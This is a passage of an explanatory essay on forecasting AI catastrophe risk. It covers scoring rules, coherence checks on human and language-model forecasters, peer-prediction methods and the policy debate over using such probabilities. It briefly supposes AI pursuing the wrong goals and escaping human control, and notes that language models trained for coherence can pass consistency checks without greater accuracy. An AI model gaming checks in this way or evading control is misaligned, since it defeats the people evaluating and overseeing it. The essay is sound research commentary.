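The distance between group medians also understates how uncertain the people in each group are. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. He and a LEAP expert could have very different medians and still each consider much of the other's range possible.

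An experiment could test whether definitions or selection explains more of the gap. In the next survey, half of the AI researchers would get the safety leaders' question, and half of the safety leaders would get the FAOL question. Wording would explain most of the gap if the researchers' date for 90% of jobs was close to 2033, while selection would explain most of it if their date stayed near the end of the century.

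Until somebody does this, averaging the rows of the table would be a mistake. The rows describe different events, and adding another survey of safety leaders would make the average date earlier without providing any new evidence about AI. The groups also read one another's forecasts and follow the same METR reports, so when several of them move to earlier dates in the same month, they may all be reacting to one piece of evidence.

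## Judging forecasters before the outcome is known

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no outcomes to build a track record from, so organisers need other ways to choose between groups of forecasters who disagree this widely. They score the same people on questions that resolve sooner, check whether each person's answers contradict one another, or score how well each person predicts other people's answers.

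### Scores that reward honest reporting

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better. Call the forecast f, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common rules are

Brier score = (f − x)²

logarithmic score = −ln f if the event happens, −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't

A forecaster who says 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% gets 0.25 either way.

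Both rules are *proper*, which means that forecasters who want the lowest expected penalty should report exactly what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on f, and it is smallest when f = p. The expected logarithmic score is

−p ln f − (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

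Its slope, (f − p) / (f(1 − f)), is negative below p and positive above it, so the lowest point is again at f = p.

Some sensible-looking rules don't reward honesty. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast f and the outcome x, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Even a proper rule can stop rewarding honesty if a tournament pays only the winner, because finishing first may require a few lucky long shots.

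The two rules treat small probabilities very differently. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%. This hundredfold underestimate raises the expected Brier score by about 1% and the expected logarithmic score by about 65%. The logarithmic rule is therefore better for judging forecasts of disasters, but it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0 about something that happens. Seven people in the XPT gave extinction from AI a probability of 0.

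*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) also recommends the logarithmic rule for catastrophes. In 1997, the study's experts on nuclear proliferation gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the other forecasters gave it 13%. No war happened, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored everyone as if a war had broken out by 2007. The experts' average Brier score was then 0.85, worse than the other forecasters' 0.73.

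### Why rare events defeat scoring

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of n independent events, and all of these probabilities are correct. The chance that none of them happens is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299, so we would need 299 cases for a 95% chance of seeing even one event. For other small probabilities, the number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the probability, which gives about 3,000 for a probability of 0.1%.

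A single event would also be weak evidence about the true probability. The chance of exactly one event in 299 cases is 15% if the true probability is 1%, and 34% if it is 0.5%.

Forecasts of human extinction can be checked against only one case. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI won't cause extinction by 2100, and its experts gave 97%. If it hasn't by then, the likelihood ratio will be 1.03 in the superforecasters' favor, so someone who began by trusting both groups equally should give the superforecasters a 50.7% chance of having been right.

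Estimates of past risk have the same problem. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody can know whether the annual risk of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war.

### The XPT questions that have resolved

The XPT had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students.

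| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The same improvement in language models produced all four of these results, so they may amount to a single surprise. If they do, the experts' view is about 3 times as likely as the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the ratio would be about 65.

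The experts' advantage didn't carry over to climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These were different experts, but the pattern suggests that specialists expect their own technology to advance quickly, which would make them look like good forecasters in fields where it does.

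Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Members of the public were far less accurate. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

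The Forecasting Research Institute found that the more accurate participants did not share a view about long-term risk, though it had hoped they would. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of catastrophe were all close to zero.

This means that picking the most accurate participants would not change the answer much. Skill may still matter for long-run forecasts, since nobody knows yet whose are right. With groups this close in skill, 38 questions may be too few to identify the best forecasters, and being right about the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging AI.

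The four AI results favour the experts, but they concern how fast AI improves, and the two groups disagreed mainly about what happens after AGI arrives. Results such as mathematics test scores are not direct evidence about that, which weakens the case for giving them more weight.

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a ratio of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.09. One yes would therefore be stronger evidence for the experts than many noes on similar questions would be for the superforecasters.

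### LEAP's forecasts of longer tasks

LEAP provides a more recent test. METR measures the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the record at the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

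On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. So AI passed the public's December forecast within three weeks and, measured in doublings, had made almost 90% of the growth the experts expected, with more than seven months left.

This is the same kind of error as in the XPT, but it is only one measurement of one quantity. A single model also brought several months of progress at once, so a forecaster could have been right about the trend and wrong about the date of the next release. A fair score is only possible at the end of the year, and it should exclude anyone who answered after 8 May.

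### Does early accuracy last?

We need old forecasts to find out whether good short-run forecasters are also good long-run forecasters. Luke Muehlhauser looked for them on behalf of Open Philanthropy in 2019. *How feasible is long-range forecasting* quotes his conclusion that it is hard to learn much from past exercises, because people often stated their forecasts too vaguely, rarely said how confident they were, and predicted things that nobody can now look up.

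The study by Tetlock and colleagues is a rare exception. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered questions about changes to national borders. All of these forecasts had resolved by 2022.

On nuclear weapons, the experts had an average Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, and the experts did better mostly because they distinguished better between countries. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. About 12% of the 25-year questions resolved as yes, so someone who answered 12% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any country. The experts' errors grew from about 0.02 for 5-year forecasts to 0.05 for 25-year ones, but they remained more accurate than the others.

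Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders, where the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors in these forecasts grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast.

Early accuracy lasted for one of the two subjects. Tetlock and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasters who do well at first lose accuracy more slowly, but they admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. The test can also count the same event more than once. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who had given this a high probability in 1997 got credit for it at 5, 10 and 25 years. Only three countries changed their nuclear status in the whole period. A stricter test would score the 25-year forecasts only on what happened after the first five years.

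Even a proven record may not help settle a dispute about the distant future. The proliferation experts gave lower probabilities than the others to nuclear war within 10 and 25 years, but the two groups gave 29% and 30% for 50 years, and 40% and 42% for 100 years. Trusting the experts more would have barely changed an estimate for these longer periods.

### Coherence checks

Organisers can also look for contradictions among a person's answers. Suppose Irene, an invented panellist, gives these answers on different pages of a long survey:

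| Question | Irene's answer |
|---|---|
| Will machines match people at every task by 2050? | 70% |
| Will people still be better at some task in 2050? | 40% |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2060? | 4% |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100? | 3% |
| The same by 2100, if machines match people by 2050? | 10% |
| The same by 2100, if they don't? | 1% |

She fails three checks. The first two events are *complements*, so exactly one of them will happen, but her probabilities add up to 110%. The next two have *nested dates*. Any catastrophe by 2060 is also a catastrophe by 2100, so the later date can't have the lower probability. Finally, her *conditional* answers have to average out to her overall answer:

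70% × 10% + 30% × 1% = 7.3%

The forecaster's overall probability of 3% is inconsistent with her other answers. To keep it and both conditional probabilities, she would have to lower her probability that machines match people by 2050 from 70% to 22%. The consistency check can't show which number is wrong, so someone has to ask her.

A computer can correct contradictory forecasts without consulting the forecaster, by changing them as little as possible to make them consistent. If somebody gives 50% to an event and 60% to its complement, the nearest consistent answers are 45% and 55%. The sum of their two Brier scores improves from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't. The correction improves the combined score whatever the outcome, but by very little. It can also make a single answer worse, as it does here if the event happens, because 45% was a worse forecast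 for it than 50%.

LEAP's medians do well on coherence checks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts who assumed rapid AI progress gave a median probability of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. Their median for such a catastrophe from any cause was 15% by 2100. The probabilities rise with later dates, as they should, and the figure for AI is lower than the figure for all causes. But medians can be coherent when individual panellists' answers aren't, so organisers should also check each person's answers.

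Checks can also reveal an unstated assumption. The LEAP experts expected METR's 80% record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months from April. Their median date for 8 hours was 2030, which means doubling roughly every two and a half to three years after 2026. Progress may slow down, so the two forecasts are compatible, but panellists who gave both should be able to say why it would slow so suddenly.

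### Does consistency go with accuracy?

There is little evidence from people that coherent forecasters are more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues compared each person's 10- and 25-year forecasts with what their 5-year forecast implied if the risk stayed constant. A constant risk of 1% a year, for example, compounds to 63% over a century, not 100%. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their answers too little for the longer periods, and the proliferation experts came closest to the constant-risk figures. This fits the idea that coherent forecasters are more accurate, but a regression showed no significant difference in coherence between experts and others.

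Language models have supplied more evidence, because researchers can ask them thousands of questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, ran ten kinds of check on models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. They measured each inconsistency by the profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee. For an event given f and its complement given g, this is

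−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

which is 0 when f and g add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% give 0.01. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give 0.06, because the same gap is more serious near 0 or 1.

The more consistent models were generally more accurate. For the check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. The complement check was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. A model that assigns 50% to every question passes the complement check but fails the conditional one, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%.

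Consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models are better at both. So Paleka and colleagues tested whether making a model more consistent would also make it more accurate. They had it answer related questions and adjusted its answers to remove contradictions. The model became more consistent on the checks they had used, but not reliably on other checks, and its forecasts did not reliably improve.

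Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a newer system, GPT-5.1 with web search. They trained a smaller model to read a set of related answers and the reasoning behind each, then revise the answers. The table compares this method with others on questions that resolved after the models' training.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nesting |
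|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent answers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did the least for accuracy, and one made the forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from revisiting the reasoning, and the contradiction was useful mainly for showing which forecasts to reconsider. If the same is true of people, an organiser should show Irene her contradictory answers and ask which she believes less, instead of adjusting them for her.

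The way questions are asked probably also affects how consistent the answers are. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two consistency tests, but those tests compared outcomes of the same event. Paleka's group asked the model each question separately. Survey organisers should likewise spread related questions out if they want to detect contradictions, or put them side by side if they want to prevent them.

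Consistency is also weaker evidence once forecasters know that organisers are checking for it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes several ways of training language models to give coherent probabilities. A model trained this way may pass every check without knowing more about the world. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that language models give coherent estimates of cyber risk, but nobody has yet shown these estimates to be accurate.

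### Scoring forecasters against one another

If nobody can observe the outcome, organisers can still score forecasts against other forecasts. In *reciprocal scoring*, each forecaster or team predicts another group's forecasts and scores better the closer it comes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce accurate answers. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best way to match them is to aim for accuracy too.

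In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. People randomly assigned to it were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using it where ordinary scoring is difficult, including for long-range scenarios and the quality of explanations.

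Scoring forecasters by how close they come to another team's median rewards conformity. Suppose Jack believes the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% but expects the other team's median to be 3%. With a squared penalty, he expects the smallest penalty if he says 3%. If he has seen worrying results that the other team hasn't, he expects to score better by leaving them out of his forecast. If everyone expects everyone else to say 3%, they can all say 3% and get perfect scores, whatever the true risk is.

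Sharing information beforehand reduces this problem, because Jack can then expect the other team to take his evidence into account. But it doesn't help when people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, as the experts and superforecasters did. Jack's score would then depend on which group he had to predict.

*Peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, asks people only for their own opinion. The organisers work out what that opinion implies about someone else's. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of being dangerous. Each reviewer independently sees a worrying sign with probability 80% if it is dangerous and 20% if it is safe. A reviewer who has seen one should think the system is 80% likely to be dangerous, so the chance that a second reviewer has also seen one is

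80% × 80% + 20% × 20% = 68%

If the second reviewer is honest, a first reviewer who has seen a worrying sign should put the chance that the second will report "worrying" at 68%, and one who hasn't should put it at 32%. The organisers enter a forecast of 68% if the first reviewer reports "worrying" and 32% otherwise, then compare it with the second reviewer's report using the Brier score. A first reviewer who has seen a worrying sign therefore expects a penalty of 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for hiding it.

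But the two reviewers can lower the penalty to 0.10 by agreeing to say "worrying" every time, because the forecast is then always 68% and the second reviewer always confirms it. The organisers also had to know the 50%, 80% and 20% beforehand, which are the kind of numbers people dispute about AI risk.

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, doesn't require the organisers to know any of these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

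information score = ln(actual share ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Suppose 100 experts answer the question "Is the risk of an AI catastrophe above 5%?" Forty say yes and predict that 35% of the panel will say yes. The other sixty say no and predict that 20% will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25% | +0.47 |
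| No | 60% | 74% | −0.20 |

The minority gets the better score, so this rule doesn't simply reward agreeing with most people. Each person also gets a second score for accurately predicting the share of people who give each answer. The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so someone who believes the answer is yes expects "yes" to be more common than other people predict. Prelec proved that answering honestly is each person's best choice if the group is large, everyone starts from the same prior, and the others are honest too.

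In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same idea to look for correct answers. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that it isn't expect most people to get it wrong, so they predict that few will say no. The correct answer, "no", is therefore more common than predicted.

This works when a minority knows something others don't, but an opinion can be surprisingly common for other reasons. People who worry about AI extinction may know one another and meet at the same conferences, while their colleagues don't know how many of them there are. "Yes" would then be surprisingly common even if they were all wrong. The assumption of a shared prior is also doubtful for AI risk, where people disagree mostly because they start from different priors.

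### What a good result certifies

| Method | What it can certify | How someone could pass and still be wrong about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Proper scores on resolved questions | Skill at similar questions | Catastrophe depends on other knowledge |
| Coherence checks | Consistency | All the answers fit together around a bad estimate |
| Reciprocal scoring | Skill at predicting other forecasters | Everyone shares the same mistake |
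| Peer prediction and truth serum | That honesty pays, if the assumptions hold | The honest opinion is mistaken |

Seed questions belong in the first row too.

We can't yet use any of these methods to choose between the XPT's two figures for extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%. The two groups had similar scores on resolved questions, and both gave extinction from AI a lower probability than extinction from all causes. Better proxies would be questions about what happens once AI is powerful, such as whether it causes serious accidents. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' answers imply about a 16% chance of this by 2031, and the superforecasters' answers about 18%. The outcome will show whether both groups are too relaxed or too worried, but not which group to trust, because their answers were almost the same. Organisers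 should therefore collect the forecasts first and then follow the questions on which the groups disagree most.

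## Reporting the number and deciding what it may be used for

A government that has to decide this year whether to restrict powerful AI models can't wait until 2030 to see how more forecasts turn out. It has several probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of ten or more, and no reliable way to choose between them. In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a government should leave these numbers out of its decision.

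### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a good record. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

Forecasters have suggested comparisons with past cases such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some forecasters use theory to estimate how much computing power AGI needs, by comparing it with the brain. But even with a perfect estimate, we wouldn't know whether people could control AGI.

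In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) answers that other serious risks also lack clear past cases. Hickman, who disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, cites James Acton, who compared forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to predicting an American election from the results before 1804, but still thought it useful to ask how much a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would raise the risk. This is a good reason to make such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people based on them, not to making them for research or to guide private decisions.

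To show how hard it is to measure forecasting skill, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so it overstates any risk smaller than that. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the better one had the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, each would need a trillion.

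Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects the gap between their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on the rare events, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a probability below 1%. Organisers could therefore detect this fault with a large set of questions about, say, earthquakes. They couldn't do so with AI catastrophes, and a forecaster who is accurate about earthquakes may be wrong about AI.

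Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimating a rare event far more than overestimating it, so an unsure forecaster will choose the higher end of their range. This last point is weak because, as they note in a footnote, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of their range. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 1% equally plausible should report about 0.5%, which is also the right number to use in a cost-benefit analysis.

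Even a skilled forecaster would not satisfy them, because a government has to justify its rules to the people who must obey them. They hold that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on openly releasing AI models, for example, would burden the companies and researchers who use them, and telling them that "the experts' median was 3%" would do little to justify it.

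Hickman, a commenter on the essay, objects that the uncertainty also applies to arguments against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about probabilities, and Hickman asks by how much. More generally, anyone who rejects a safety measure because its downsides outweigh its benefits implies that the risk is below some level, whether or not they state it.

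Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this by rejecting the measure as illegitimate rather than as poor value. But people who would die in a catastrophe could also reasonably object that they never accepted that risk. The duty to justify is a good reason to demand more evidence for a ban than for a research grant, but it doesn't lower the probability.

### Numbers as accountable statements

Hickman's main defence of numbers is that people make claims about the future anyway, using words such as "negligible" that readers interpret very differently. A number is also easier to check, as one of her examples shows by accident. She imagines a sceptic who thinks the chance of extinction from AI is one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened.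 That scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, so the sceptic's overall estimate should be at least ten times higher. Nobody could have found this contradiction if the sceptic had only said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

She also thinks that changes in a forecast are informative. Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that forecasters can combine conflicting news better than most readers could. But they could watch troop movements, and they found out within weeks whether they were right.

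### Reasons for wide uncertainty

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than help them. Besides anchoring and long chains of conditions, he describes several other ways the estimates can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

One mistake is extrapolating too far from limited data. The death tolls of 13,000 terrorist attacks follow a clear pattern, and extending it to the whole of humanity gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. But the extrapolation goes seven orders of magnitude beyond the recorded death tolls, which span only three. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower.

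Probabilities also have no natural limits that would restrict the error in a guess. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, but has no comparable limits when guessing the probability of extinction.

People can also exaggerate a risk out of modesty. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure Yellowstone won't have a huge eruption in the next 50 years, so he puts the chance at 5%. Scientists put it at about 1 in 14,000.

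A prominent person's first guess can become the moderate view because everybody else stays close to it. If that person had said 0.1% instead of 5%, the consensus might now be 0.1%.

### What both sides have written since

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, goes further and argues that the risks at the top of a ranking are especially likely to be overestimates. Suppose one threat has a true probability of 0.25% and another has 1%, but a researcher estimates them at 2% and 1.1%. The first will come top because of the error. This is the *optimizer's curse*, and it gets worse as the number of threats and the size of the errors increase.

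He simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats and whose estimates are typically within a factor of 100 of the truth. The estimate for the top-ranked threat was typically about 60,000 times too high. But this result depends on how dangerous the threats are assumed to be. In the model, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%, so an estimate of 1% is nearly always too high. He chose this scale to make the estimates resemble published ones, and he warns that the true distribution is unknown. Someone who thinks advanced AI differs from a random threat on such a list would start from a different prior and get a smaller correction.

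Narayanan and Kapoor repeated their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025. They added that the effects of a policy are as uncertain as the risk, and that we may not know whether a policy makes things better or worse. They also compared a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing the wrong goals with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. They think research could similarly show whether such an AI catastrophe is possible. This is more hopeful than their 2024 essay, which said there was little evidence that could change anybody's mind.

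The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) proposes a test that doesn't need a probability. A measure needs stronger justification if it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these conditions apply, the stronger the justification must be. But the paper doesn't specify how strong, and a government deciding whether a danger is serious enough to justify a measure will still have to judge how likely the danger is.

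Forecasters have meanwhile put more effort into conditional questions and smaller harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of May and June 2026, for example, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Governments have acted while the dispute continues. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

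### The break-even probability

How accurate a probability has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that costs 500 units. If the probability of the catastrophe is p, the measure prevents an expected loss of

½ × p × 500 = 250p

It is worth its cost if 250p is greater than 1, so p must be above 1/250, or 0.4%. The table applies this threshold to the five experts' answers, which ranged from 0.0001% to 40%.

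| Pooling rule | Probability | Expected loss prevented | Gain after paying for the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.2% | 25.5 | +24.5 |
| Median | 1% | 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.37% | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The experts' answers are the same in every row, so the policy here depends on the pooling rule. It can also depend on which group is asked, since the XPT's experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 3% and its superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

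Other decisions need much less precision. If the measure cost only 0.1 units, the break-even probability would be 0.04%, and all three pooling rules would favour it. If it cost 30 units, the break-even probability would be 12%, and all three would reject it. The philosopher Toby Ord says that his published estimates are meant to show the right order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls this statement surprisingly confident. An estimate of 1% that could be ten times too high or too low would be good enough for the measures that cost 0.1 and 30 units, but not for the one that costs 1 unit.

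The effect of the measure matters as much as the probability. If the measure removed 5% of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability would rise from 0.4% to 4%. It might also backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. If it has a 75% chance of halving the risk and a 25% chance of doubling it, it removes an eighth of the risk on average, and the break-even probability is 1.6%. If the chance of doubling the risk rises to one in three, the average effect is zero, and the measure isn't worth taking at any probability.

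Another commenter on the 2024 essay asks what the probability would be without the measure. For an asteroid, this is clearly the chance of a collision if nobody deflects it. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want systems that do what they ask, so a world with no safety work is hard to imagine. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by estimating the risk with and without one measure, assuming everything else continues as it otherwise would.

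### When the estimates fall on both sides of the line

Suppose officials can only say that the risk is between 0.37% and 10.2%. They could choose the policy that does tolerably well at both ends. One common rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. If the risk is 0.37%, adopting the measure that costs 1 unit produces a net loss of about 0.1 units. If the risk is 10.2%, rejecting it gives up a net gain of 24.5 units. Officials following this rule would therefore adopt the measure.

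This rule gives too much influence to the top of the range, which a single pessimist on the panel could set. If the range starts at 0, adopting the measure wastes at most 1 unit, so the rule favours adopting it whenever the top of the range is above 0.8%.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help whatever the risk is, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build the expertise to evaluate AI systems, which would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. These policies are fairly cheap and have other benefits, so people who disagree about the probability can agree on them. But the policies may not be enough if the risk really is 10%. Some proposals for making society more resilient could do harm. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor favour open AI models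 but admit that these might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Officials could also pay for more information. Suppose a stricter measure costs 10 units and halves the risk, so that it breaks even at a risk of 4%. An official thinks there is a 10% chance that the pessimists understand AI correctly and the risk is 10.2%, and a 90% chance that the optimists do and the risk is 0.37%. The overall risk is then about 1.4%, so the official rejects the measure. A study that revealed which group was right would have a 10% chance of leading the official to adopt the measure and gain 15.5 units, so the study would be worth up to 1.55 units. For the measure that costs 1 unit, the study would be worth less than 0.1 units, because the official would adopt that measure anyway and would lose very little if it proved unnecessary.

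Such a study is hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks looking for questions that divided worried people from sceptics, and the best one it found would have closed only a small part of the gap between the two groups. Research also takes time, and *Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting even though delay has its own risks.

A third option is to decide now what to do if certain signs appear. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. The stricter measure would be worthwhile only if a sign raised the official's probability from 1.4% to 4%, which requires the sign to be about three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Sceptics may accept such a plan because they don't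 expect to see the sign.

People don't always react to a sign as they said they would, which is a reason to make the commitment binding. After AI matched virologists on a written test, for example, forecasts of a deadly epidemic did not rise as an earlier panel's answers had implied. The sign may also come too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, officials may have to make the most important decisions before they have the evidence. LawAI adds that a government needs years to build the institutions to carry out the response. Officials who choose this option therefore have to fund some of the preparation before they see the sign.

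### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The break-even calculation can go wrong when the loss is enormous. Some people count everyone who might ever live among the victims of extinction. According to *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Nick Bostrom argues that, even on his most conservative assumptions, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. Such values are far too high, according to the post.

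If we raise the loss in our example from 500 units to 5 billion, the break-even probability falls from 0.4% to 0.00000004%. Nobody can tell whether a risk is above or below that, and nearly any proposal would pass. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists outweighs every other consideration because the reward is infinite.

Ignoring all probabilities below some limit would stop this, but the limit would be arbitrary, and anyone could get under it by dividing a risk into smaller parts. It makes more sense to require evidence of a policy's effect. A policy that might reduce the risk by a billionth might just as easily increase it by as much. Unless someone can show which is more likely, multiplying that billionth by a huge loss gives no reason to adopt the policy.

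Defenders of AI forecasts can fairly reply that 1% is not a tiny probability. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent research and precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that with billions of lives at stake, 1% would also seem to justify stopping AI development, so the figure needs a better basis than a guess. These positions are compatible if more drastic measures require stronger evidence, because a rough estimate of 1% can then justify a research programme but not a ban.

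### A checklist for reporting

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and they praise the XPT for doing so. They don't want forecasters to stop publishing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise accepts that a single probability can be informative if readers know the deadline, the assumptions, the evidence and exactly what counts as the outcome.

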